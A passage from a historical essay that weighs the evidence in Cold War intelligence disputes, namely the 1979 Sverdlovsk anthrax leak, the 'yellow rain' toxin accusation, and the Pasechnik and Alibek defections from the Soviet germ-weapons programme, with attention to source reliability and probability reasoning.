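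Winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the airport's reports during the rest of April. If the strip had nothing to do with the weather, and the investigators would have accepted a match on any of the three days from 2 to 4 April, the chance of a coincidence was about 6%. A release would make a match nearly certain, and so about 17 times as likely, which would raise a 50% probability of a release to 94%. This rough calculation leaves out the strip itself, which is even harder to explain by contaminated meat. Meat sold at the ceramics factory might explain the sick workers there, but hardly the sick reservists.

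The incubation times also stopped being a puzzle. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before illness was nine or ten days and the longest was 43. Monkey experiments had produced delays of up to about 90 days, and researchers had published such results in 1956 and 1966. Both Meselson and the American analysts had relied on a textbook figure based on very few human cases.

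Nobody has explained why no victim of inhaled anthrax was under 24. The head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee had also objected that a leak should have struck hardest close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins, so it reaches more people at lower doses. In their model, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold.

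Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered the bacterium's genome from two victims' preserved tissue. It was a natural strain closely related to two vaccine strains, and it showed no sign of genetic engineering or selection for drug resistance. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* had earlier found the genetic evidence consistent with reports that the leaked strain was one the Soviets had taken from a rodent in the 1950s and turned into a weapon. But the map remains better evidence of a leak than the genetic work, because a natural strain could also have come from a sheep.

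### The details Washington got wrong

The accusation had several parts, and they did not fare equally well.

| Early US claim or report | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| An explosion released the spores | Maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent |
| Perhaps 1,000 or more people died | The Russian government's list has 68 names |
| Meat killed the later victims | A single airborne release accounts for most or all cases |
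| Soldiers handled the outbreak almost alone | Civilian health services ran the response |
| Kilograms of spores escaped | Meselson and colleagues estimated a few milligrams to nearly a gram |

The number of dead is still uncertain. *The sepsis model*, a review of research on inhaled anthrax, cites an estimate of about 100.

The dispute over how much anthrax was released mattered most, because the intelligence committee had inferred an illegal purpose from the quantity. The treaty allows research on defences against germ weapons, and the committee reasoned that so many victims meant more anthrax than such research needs. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release from the 2% death rate in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 km downwind. They first used animal data suggesting that a dose of nine inhaled spores would kill 2% of people. Other data and assumptions gave a release 150 times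 larger, but still under a gram, which a defensive laboratory might conceivably have lost. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American germ-weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate and still believed that pounds of anthrax had been released.

The map could not show what the laboratory was for. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness*, asked why Moscow would have lied so elaborately about a research accident. People from the Soviet programme later described the site as an anthrax production plant, which supports Washington's claim that its purpose was illegal, even if Washington's estimate of the quantity was far too high. Russia's defence ministry has not accepted this. In 1998 one of its generals said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's list includes five residents of Compound 19.

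### Doubt without access

Meselson was independent of Washington, but his information about the patients came largely from Moscow. The Soviet physicians chose the photographs, supplied the figures and took questions from American scientists. The official report to Washington, by contrast, was two and a half pages long, and the State Department (1988) complained in a cable that Moscow was dealing mainly with private groups.

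A consistent story is weak evidence when the teller controls all the facts that might contradict it. If an innocent government would give a consistent account 95% of the time, and a guilty one with several years to prepare would do so 80% of the time, hearing such an account should lower belief in a laboratory leak from 50% to about 46%. Meselson and the memo's author lowered their belief considerably more than that.

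Internal Soviet papers show how deliberately the government controlled information about the outbreak. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published a draft memo from December 1989 that recorded a decision to keep attributing the outbreak to natural causes. When the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information with the Americans, the defence minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down.

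Meselson had kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk and investigate. One Soviet official agreed, then withdrew permission after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Later the health minister agreed, then sent word that no evidence was left. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson needed an invitation from someone in Sverdlovsk, so he telephoned an American physicist who had once worked there to ask for a contact. The physicist's former colleague from Sverdlovsk happened to be visiting that day and came to the phone.

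## The yellow rain accusation, 1981

While Meselson was trying to get to Sverdlovsk, he was disputing another American charge against Moscow. In a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Washington had made similar accusations before, but Haig now claimed to have physical evidence from Southeast Asia, which he said contained "abnormally high levels of three potent mycotoxins", or poisons made by moulds. The three were trichothecenes, a family whose best-known member is T-2. *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (Haig 1982) set out the full case to Congress six months later. The alleged weapon was called yellow rain because most witnesses described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft and pattered on roofs.

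Most witnesses from Laos were Hmong, a mountain people whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces in the 1960s. After the communists won in 1975, they attacked the remaining Hmong fighters and their villages, and tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) counts 260 reported attacks and at least 6,500 reported deaths in Laos by the end of 1981. In Cambodia there were 124 reported attacks and 981 reported deaths. Most of these reports came from the Khmer Rouge, who were fighting the Vietnamese army that had overthrown them.

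American officials relied on interviews with refugees and guerrillas, on leaves and yellow scrapings they handed in, and on tests of their blood, urine and tissue. They also cited secret intelligence from defectors, satellites and intercepted messages. A classified estimate of February 1982 conceded that the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof but called the case "thoroughly convincing". But much of this evidence came from the same people. The refugees' symptoms had first suggested toxins, and refugees and guerrillas then supplied most of the samples meant to confirm their accounts.

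### From a leaf to a speech

The symptoms had puzzled the Americans for two years. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told a US Senate hearing that a medical team's interviews pointed to a nerve agent, a riot-control agent and something nobody could identify. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, proposed trichothecenes as the cause, since they can produce blisters, vomiting and internal bleeding.

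*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified memos to trace the sample behind Haig's speech. In March 1981 a Thai officer gave an American embassy official some vegetation. It reportedly came from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water and walking through an area with a strange smell. The soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients thought they had chronic malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue. The Army's chemical laboratory divided up the vegetation and gave Watson a leaf and stem, with a note that the sample was mouldy. A contractor passed this portion to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, who reported finding three trichothecenes.

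Tucker repeats a different history of the sample, in which someone collected it from a battlefield within 24 hours of an attack. If the declassified account is right, nobody had witnessed an attack, and the leaf carried an obvious possible source of mould toxins.

Watson reported the result to the other agencies on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked her for a publishable version. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised" because nobody had repeated the test, but they complied after hearing that the news would come out anyway. On 3 September Burt advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment, to secure "the maximum impact". When Haig spoke ten days later, the physical evidence he had was one laboratory's test of one leaf and stem.

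### What the laboratories found

Mirocha later reported toxins in four more environmental samples, and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University also found toxins in a yellow powder that ABC News had obtained. The highest levels came from another powder, C-168-81, allegedly collected after an aircraft sprayed a site in Laos. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) gives Mirocha's figures for it as 143 parts per million of T-2 and 27 of a related toxin. Some blood and urine samples had only a few parts per billion.

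These amounts are small. Tucker puts the lethal oral dose of T-2 for a man at about 35 milligrams, so a victim would have to swallow roughly 245 grams of the most toxic powder reported. T-2 may be more dangerous when inhaled, and supporters of the charge argued that much of the toxin had decayed before testing. But such small amounts of a natural substance are difficult to detect, and a trace of contamination can produce a false positive.

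The first defence against contamination is a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held a sample between its collection and the laboratory. The chain for the ABC powder was weak. A Hmong soldier reportedly scraped the powder off vegetation in Laos and gave it to an American in a refugee camp, who passed it to ABC. ABC gave it to a private laboratory, which moved it to new vials and sent it to Rosen. He found about 50 parts per million of each of three trichothecenes, along with signs of polyethylene glycol, a synthetic chemical that he argued ruled out a natural origin. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983), in *Origin of Yellow Rain*, replied that American industry made more than 100 million pounds of the chemical and its derivatives a year, for uses that included treating paper and lubricating moulds, so it could have entered the sample at any stage. Custody was also a weakness in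 the later American case against a Sudanese factory, which relied on a single soil sample.

Government chemists in several countries tried to repeat the findings.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 of blood or urine | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |
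| French defence laboratory | Number not given | None |

The Army and Porton Down both tested portions of sample C-168-81 and found no toxin. Meselson and Robinson argue that either laboratory should have detected even a few parts per million.

Watson and other supporters of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down during months of storage. They had some evidence, because a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But this also makes Mirocha's original finding harder to explain, since the leaf from Cambodia was about four months old when he tested it.

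The blood results had a similar problem. Animal studies suggested that half the T-2 in blood disappears every few hours, but most of the positive samples came from people who reported an attack between one and ten weeks earlier. With a half-life of six hours, less than one part in 250 million would remain after a week. Any toxin in those samples probably came from a more recent exposure, perhaps mouldy food, or from contamination in the laboratory. The best independent corroboration in the case came from Mirocha and Rosen, who both found toxins in tissue from a dead Khmer Rouge soldier. But he had died about five weeks after the alleged attack, and the toxin was most concentrated in his stomach and intestines.

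Mirocha's laboratory had published more than 20 papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled them in much larger quantities. The Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every test to get reliable results. Mirocha has never accepted that his samples became contaminated. He told Hillmer and Yang (*Ignorance as Bias*, 2017) that he had no way to run a controlled experiment at the time but was confident that "we found what we said we found".

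### The missing comparisons

A control sample comes from a place or person unaffected by the alleged attack but otherwise as similar as possible. If the controls contain the toxin too, finding it in a victim proves little. Haig's report stated that the controls were clean. *Moscow's Poison War*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, repeated this citing Haig's report, so it added no independent corroboration.

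By 1983, environmental tests had found toxins in six of 63 samples from alleged attack sites and in none of 16 controls. If the six positive results had been distributed at random among all 79 samples, all six would have come from the attack sites about one time in four. The controls were also a poor match. At least nine came from a different season, and the people who gave control blood had eaten a different diet from the alleged victims and were apparently healthy.

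Accounts of the human controls conflict directly. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from the Army's medical intelligence centre that lists 146 people as controls, 24 of them positive, and concludes that the blood and urine results "cannot be used as evidence" of toxin weapons. Katz and Singer (2007), drawing on thousands of declassified pages in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain*, report that every control was negative. They also report 146 people, but as alleged victims, 26 of them positive. The shared figure suggests that the two accounts may classify some of the same people differently. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples no longer exist, but an audit of the original laboratory records might resolve the conflict.

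Haig had also said that the toxins were not native to the region. Canadian investigators found measurable levels of them in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand who had reported no attack. They also studied a Thai village where yellow spots had appeared in February 1982 without making anyone ill. Some of the spots contained trace amounts of toxin, comparable to natural levels in stored grain, and a leaf from the site carried a mould that produces trichothecenes. Watson objected that the controls in the blood study were soldiers in Bangkok who ate refrigerated food, in which such moulds can grow. He added that only one of 13 Thai mould strains made the toxins in the laboratory.

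The natural background of the toxin was probably low, though not zero. Seeley and colleagues acknowledged in a letter to Scientific American (1986) that the hundreds of negative results from the government laboratories made a common natural toxin almost as unlikely as a weapon. Laboratory error is therefore the most likely explanation for many of the positive results. Meselson and his colleagues had at first put more weight on mouldy food.

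### Pollen and bees

Even in sample C-168-81, the reported toxins made up less than 0.02% of the powder. American laboratories had been testing yellow spots since 1979 without identifying the rest of the material. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material, and all were mainly pollen.

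At a press briefing that November, Watson suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose. She said that once the liquid dried, people would stir up the dust and breathe it in, and grains of that size would stay in the lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not readily turn into dust. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf. A factory batch sprayed from a tank should have left much the same mix in every drop.

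In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley recognised them as bee droppings. Bees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell, and the grains in yellow rain were hollow. Ashton and colleagues found that 43 droppings from an Asian honeybee averaged 3.3 mm across and 25 spots from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 mm.

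Nobody yet knew whether these bees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like rain. In March 1984, Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee specialist watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within a few minutes. The bees were flying too high to see easily. An American government team saw similar showers the next month. In 1976, villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had also mistaken bee droppings for poison and called them yellow rain. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes later research in which bees lost about a fifth of their weight on these flights, apparently to help keep the nest cool. It also reports that most scientists came to accept Meselson's explanation.

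Bee droppings explain the spots but not the reported deaths. This explanation still seriously weakened the toxin claim, because witnesses had identified the spots as the poison. Trichothecenes barely evaporate, so aircraft would have had to spread them as a liquid or powder. A lethal quantity should have left some residue, but witnesses had collected only bee droppings from the alleged spraying.

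### The interviews

The early interviewers had mostly spoken to people who already claimed to have seen an attack. The Army team of 1979 let its Hmong interpreters choose the interviewees, and its questionnaire began with a question about their health "prior to this incident". Many refugees also hoped that cooperating would help them get asylum in the West. Jeanne Guillemin later examined records of 217 interviews and found only five that included the full set of symptoms in Haig's report. Bloody vomiting appeared in just 8% of the interviews.

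In November 1983 a joint team from the Defense and State Departments began to re-interview witnesses and compare their accounts. One man had claimed to have seen attacks on a village. When the team asked how he could have seen them while fighting in distant jungle, he said others had told him. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, but he had never seen one. Three neighbouring families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

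That last finding undermines some of the secret evidence. Haig's report claimed that intelligence showed military activity "at the time and place of every incident" involving lethal agents, but many of those times must have been guesses. Katz and Singer found that reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence more than 60% of the time. That match rate means little unless we know how often false reports would also have matched. If there was military activity at around half of the dates and places a refugee might have named, the likelihood ratio is only 60 divided by 50, or 1.2.

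The government also withheld evidence that weakened its case. Haig's report relied on a Lao pilot who had defected and "surmised" that the coloured smoke from his rockets was poison. He had fired the rockets himself but apparently did not know what was in them. A US Air Force officer who re-interviewed him thought it very unlikely that they held chemical agents, and the embassy cabled this to Washington in January 1981, more than a year before Haig's report. A later cable reported that the joint team had, by late 1985, found the information on yellow rain in Laos too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The public learned of both cables only through freedom-of-information requests.

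### Whether there were any chemical attacks

The claim that Soviet-supplied trichothecenes were killing people was inflated, and most outside scientists reject it. Someone could still have used a different chemical. Tucker, who calls the matter unsettled, notes that North Vietnamese forces appear to have used an unidentified incapacitating agent against American troops in 1968 and 1969. Something similar might have killed frail people in the Hmong villages. A UN team reached no firm conclusion in 1982, partly because Laos refused to let it in, but it would not dismiss the circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical.

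Katz and Singer make the strongest case for attacks. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks and scored most of them on trustworthiness and on fit with each explanation. Deliberate attack as an explanation averaged 7.64 out of 10, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They conclude that someone used lethal chemicals or toxins, though they cannot identify the agent, the attackers' purpose or who was responsible. They also point out that bees cannot account for 69 reported attacks in Afghanistan, or for the quarter of all reports that involved no aircraft.

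Their scores look more precise than they are. Several blocks rely partly on the same refugees, so scoring each block separately counts some evidence more than once. Katz and Singer admit that researcher bias could greatly affect the result. They tested the method on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*. They got the right answer each time, but detective writers usually provide enough clues to solve the case.

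Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. Interviewees mentioned rockets in more than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report, yet nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition. Meselson and Robinson also cite a retired CIA officer whose colleagues questioned hundreds of captured or defecting Vietnamese soldiers and learned nothing about such weapons. This is substantial evidence against the hundreds of attacks that Haig alleged, but it cannot exclude a few. Even a few attacks would not vindicate his charge against Moscow, which rested largely on the inference that Laos and Vietnam could not have made the toxins themselves.

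Many Hmong believe that scientists and journalists dismissed what they had lived through. In 2012 the American radio programme Radiolab interviewed Eng Yang, who described himself as a survivor of yellow rain, and pressed him on the bee explanation until his niece, who was interpreting, protested emotionally. Hillmer and Yang, who take no side on the weapon, object that the programme omitted Katz and Singer's research and did not translate Eng Yang's remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. That remark is relevant evidence, though several Hmong had identified such droppings as the poison when investigators showed them samples. Even if the toxin claim is wrong, Hmong villagers did die in large numbers. They were under bombardment, short of food and exposed to disease, and they could have been honestly mistaken about what fell from the sky.

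### The pressure to accuse

Jimmy Carter's administration made the first accusations of chemical warfare, but Ronald Reagan's officials had more to gain from a treaty violation. They were challenging Moscow's record on arms control, including at Sverdlovsk, and wanted to modernise America's own chemical weapons. Bowman (1983), an analyst at the research service that advises Congress, described a debate over whether such violations should end arms-control talks. He judged the evidence "very strong", but also reported critics' doubts about custody, natural background levels and the small number of samples.

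Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, later told Tucker that intelligence is not a courtroom and that waiting for proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. That is a reasonable defence of investigating quickly and raising the alarm, but it hardly justifies announcing an unrepeated test as established evidence, especially when Burt was delaying the news for effect. In 1994 three scientists at the Army's own chemical research centre called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

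Secrecy also made it harder for allies to correct the error. In June 1982 the British government told Parliament that mycotoxins had probably been used. Porton Down's tests then repeatedly found none, but the government did not publish the results until May 1986. Meanwhile, internal American documents and press reports claimed that Britain was hiding confirmation to protect its relations with Moscow. As with the Soviet submarine detector, people took the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment.

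The Reagan administration was still repeating the charge in 1987. At his 1991 confirmation hearing to lead the CIA, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false. The government had not withdrawn the allegation about Southeast Asia when Tucker wrote in 2001, and ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), from an oral-history archive of American diplomats, reports that it had never done so.

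## Pasechnik and Alibek on the Soviet germ-weapons programme, 1989 to 1992

Unlike the witnesses to yellow rain, Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov had seen inside Soviet weapons laboratories. Pasechnik, who ran one in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 instead of flying home from a trip to Paris. Alibekov, who had been one of his superiors and later shortened his name to Ken Alibek, left for the United States three years later. Both men had worked for Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency, and both said that its real purpose was to develop germ weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced by treaty. They were right about that, but less reliable about what the Soviet armed forces meant to do with the weapons.

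### A civilian agency run by a general

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces Biopreparat to a top-secret decree of 1971, the year before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet biology then lagged far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed an agronomist who rejected genetics. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and found that promising weapons was the surest way to get it. Former weapons scientists mostly credit Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, with winning over the leadership.

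Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and that little more than 15% of the work at any site was civilian. Some of the sites were workshops and garages, which may be why Alibek counts only about forty. The Defence Ministry had its own germ-weapons institutes, with perhaps another 15,000 staff. Biopreparat's chief, Yury Kalinin, was a general. Alibek was an army colonel, but he never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one of which described him as a civilian.

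Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, recalled in a PBS Frontline interview (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed Moscow had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. They also disagreed over whether the programme was tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to cripple an enemy's homeland and decide a war.

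Western governments were harder to convince than their analysts. After the treaty, they had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and in 1979 a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". The analysts based their suspicions partly on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, where they were right, and partly on the "yellow rain" reports from Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, where they were probably wrong. Davis remembers academics dismissing such worries throughout the decade, and the yellow rain affair probably added to the doubts.

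### What Pasechnik knew at first hand

Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations. It could not handle highly dangerous germs inside the city limits, so it worked on equipment and processes, such as drying germs and milling them into powder. It also studied how cruise missiles might spread the germs. Pasechnik had direct access to this work and knew its purpose. He could also describe, with less authority, research at other institutes, including efforts to make plague bacteria deadlier and harder to treat.

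Pasechnik's former colleagues took some comfort from the gaps in his knowledge. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), recalls that Biopreparat's managers expected much of what he could tell the West to be "hearsay at best", since he had never worked in weapons production. They had every reason to hope so, but their doubts had some basis. For example, Pasechnik told interviewers what Ovchinnikov had written in the memorandum that proposed the programme, but he had never read it and had only heard the gist from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

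British specialists from several fields questioned Pasechnik for months and brought in their American colleagues early. They could compare his answers with what they already knew. Davis does not describe the individual checks in either of his accounts, so outsiders still cannot judge how rigorous they were. Like other defectors, Pasechnik had a reason to sound important, since he needed a new home and was four years from compulsory retirement in the Soviet Union. But he had named real institutes at real addresses, which inspectors could in principle visit.

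Pasechnik changed British views of the programme's scale and purpose more than of its existence. Davis says his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's claims, because it settled the argument over whether the Soviet weapons were tactical or strategic. The Soviets were working on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and so make sense mainly as weapons against whole populations. Over the following months, Davis and his colleagues learned that the programme they had known only in outline was a "huge, sophisticated, expensive" network that had been running since the early 1970s.

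### The protest of May 1990

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The date comes from Soviet papers that Hoffman published through the National Security Archive, including detailed notes by the deputy foreign minister who received the ambassadors. Later accounts give earlier dates. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, puts the protest in mid-March 1990. Alibek puts it in late 1989, which shows that a witness with excellent access can be right about an event but wrong by several months about its date.

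The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a very selective account of the programme. Two days after that, the US secretary of state, James Baker, joined Shevardnadze on a sightseeing trip to the monastery at Zagorsk and handed him a paper on the subject in the car. The Defence Ministry's institute for viral weapons was near the town. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's answer, and the talking points he took to Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

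### Four institutes in two weeks

After long negotiations, a small American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Davis says the West was worried about these institutes. Alibek, who reluctantly hosted the visit at Kalinin's request, says the Soviet side chose them. The Defence Ministry refused to open its own sites, and Biopreparat offered Pasechnik's institute because staff there believed they had already destroyed the evidence. Alibek had the two most sensitive institutes disinfected before the team arrived. The hosts told the bus driver not to hurry, filled the mornings with speeches and put cognac on the tables.

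At Obolensk, a centre for work on bacteria south of Moscow, Davis produced a map and pointed to the building that held the newest explosive test chamber. Alibek assumed that the map came from satellite photographs, because Pasechnik could not have known about the chamber. If he was right, the map independently corroborated Pasechnik's account. Inside, the lights did not work, and when Davis took out a torch, one of the hosts seized it and would not let go. Davis eventually saw heavy dents in the steel near the door. He took them as a sign of explosive tests, which show how a bomb would spread germs. The guide said that workmen had used hammers because the door fitted badly.

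The hammer story was more incriminating than the dents it was meant to explain. According to Alibek, staff had rehearsed saying that they set off explosives to learn how to protect Soviet soldiers. That would have been a much better answer, because the treaty allowed defensive work and the visitors could not easily have disproved it. Still, the hammer story was not conclusive, since Soviet officials also lied about plenty of harmless things. Davis later described the struggle in much the same way as Alibek, who had heard about it from the guide. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because by 1998 Alibek had entertained at least one member of the visiting team at his home in Virginia.

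Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, was the most worrying stop. The World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to keep smallpox virus. When the visitors asked whether Vector had any, their hosts said no, then halted the tour for an hour or so to telephone for instructions. The team asked to take air samples and swabs, but let the matter drop when Alibek replied that they would have to wait while he sought permission. He writes that he had feared for months that they would bring equipment to detect viral DNA, which would have found smallpox at once, but they brought none.

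In Leningrad the team found Pasechnik's milling machine, which had been too heavy to move. The deputy director told them it was for milling salt. Few outsiders could have guessed that a civilian institute had such a machine, so finding it supported Pasechnik's account of his own work far better than another suspicious building would have. The team left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they had seen no weapons and took home no samples, so a determined sceptic could still have explained the evidence away.

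### Alibek, Yeltsin and the Kremlin papers

In December 1991 a Soviet delegation made the return visit to the United States. Alibek, who was part of it, was convinced that the Americans had a secret programme, but he found abandoned buildings. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he says that the general in charge of the military side had threatened to fire his subordinates if they found no evidence of an American programme. This was as clear a case of politicisation as any in the West. Alibek reported that there was no such programme. By February 1992 he had resigned from the army and from Biopreparat, and he defected later that year.

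Alibek had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, after 13 years in its laboratories, and could describe parts of the agency that Pasechnik had never seen. His account supported Pasechnik's on the main point. Each was an independent witness to his own work, but they had worked for the same organisation and heard the same talk. If both said that the army planned to use a particular weapon, they might have been repeating the same rumour.

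Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in early 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. Davis recalls Yeltsin telling British leaders that he had discovered it was still running and would try to close it. Leitenberg says the United States forced him to admit this publicly. A new president who needed Western goodwill might have conceded more than he knew, so the admission is weaker evidence than an unprompted one would have been. Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew the admission, and Russia now says all the Soviet research was defensive.

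The best corroboration came later, in documents Hoffman published in 2010. He drew them from a large collection of papers on the arms industry kept by Vitaly Katayev, who had worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet officials had written them for one another and had no reason to invent a crime by their own side. Leitenberg adds that Politburo papers show the leadership discussing the programme from November 1986, under the name "Special Problems". The leaders considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. This evidence vindicates the core of the Western charge, that Moscow was running a large offensive programme in breach of the treaty.

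The papers are less reliable on details, because the officials also lied to each other. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal, but Hoffman, more cautiously, finds his role unclear before Zaikov's letter of May 1990. Alibek, who collected signatures at the foreign ministry but did not sit in the Politburo, wrote that only four leaders knew the full secret and that it had been kept from Shevardnadze. The papers, however, show Shevardnadze taking part in discussions of the concealment by 1990.

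### What a laboratory chief could not know

Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many former Biopreparat scientists for a history of the programme. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about top-level military decisions. They picked up what they knew of those decisions mostly from military scientists, during joint projects or in relaxed moments. Zilinskas calls their views on how the army would have used the weapons "educated conjectures".

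Those conjectures disagree even about the target. Many of the interviewees said it was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners. Alibek named large American cities. Leitenberg thinks the targets must have been Europe and China, because the only delivery systems he could confirm were sprayers on medium-range bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft, and neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

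Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, points out that much remains unknown. The history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas draws mostly on bench scientists and their managers, and it describes many germs but only two weapons. Carus finds it hard to believe that such an enormous programme produced so little of military use. The missing weapons may still be secret, or they may never have existed, because the biologists who started the programme wanted laboratories more than bombs.

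Alibek's stockpile figures need the same caution. He told Frontline that the Soviet Union had kept about 20 tons of plague at Kirov and about 20 tons of smallpox at Zagorsk, and had produced hundreds of tons of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. All three sites belonged to the Defence Ministry, not to Biopreparat. The Politburo discussed destroying stockpiles, which strongly suggests that they existed but does not confirm his tonnages.

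### Alibek's disputed claims

Alibek's memoir opens with a meeting at army headquarters in 1988. The general who ran the army's germ-weapons directorate told him of a decision to put germs on the SS-18, a giant missile that could reach the United States. He asked Alibek to help three colonels work out how long the missiles would take to prepare. By his own account, Alibek had never met anyone from the colonels' unit before and never saw the three men again. So he had direct access to the planning but not to a finished weapon. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets ever had a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile.

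Davis supports the missile claim, but his account conflicts with Alibek's. In 1999 he wrote that multiple-warhead missiles carrying plague had been ready for launch before 1985, and he mentioned the SS-18 in that context. Alibek says that nobody had considered the SS-18 for germs until 1988. The simplest way to reconcile Alibek with the historians is to suppose that the plan he heard about was real but never completed. Alibek's account of the target cities also varied. In his memoir he says New York and Chicago came up at later meetings, but he told Frontline that "we can assume" such cities were targets.

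Alibek has also said that Soviet scientists tried to combine smallpox with genes from other viruses. When Frontline asked him why anyone would alter smallpox, he compared it to building ever larger nuclear bombs, which explains a motive but isn't evidence that the work succeeded. Russian officials dismissed the claim as nonsense, saying smallpox was terrible enough already. Davis took it seriously but placed the work "right at the edge" of the programme, among the ideas that weapons designers were considering for the future. Zilinskas accepts that the programme genetically altered germs to make them better weapons, but Leitenberg says the stockpiles of 1990 still held only unmodified strains. It is therefore credible that the programme did research on combined viruses, but not established that it produced a finished weapon.

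Alibek's weakest claim is that Soviet aircraft attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders, a disease of horses that can also disable people, sometime between 1982 and 1984. He based it on a senior officer's casual remark. He grew more confident after an American official mentioned unexplained outbreaks among the guerrillas, and again when a Russian magazine reported in 1998 that the army had made germs for use in Afghanistan. But the magazine described germs that damage machinery, so Alibek had to suppose that its source had confused two related bacteria. Disease is common among guerrillas in any war, and the yellow rain investigations had already shown that matching illnesses to suspected attacks can mislead.

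By the time the memoir appeared, Alibek was working for an American research and development company. He described biodefence consulting as a "booming mini-industry" and was telling audiences that the United States needed a national programme to protect against germ weapons. He says he sidestepped approaches from South Korea, France and a contact with links to Israel, some of which promised substantial sums. Even so, his standing now depended on the threat being large. That gives much less reason to doubt his core account, which he gave to American officials in 1992 and 1993 and which other evidence supports, than to doubt claims outside his own work that reached the public only later. Outsiders cannot read his debriefing records, so they cannot tell how much he later added to his account.

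### Why London and Washington kept quiet

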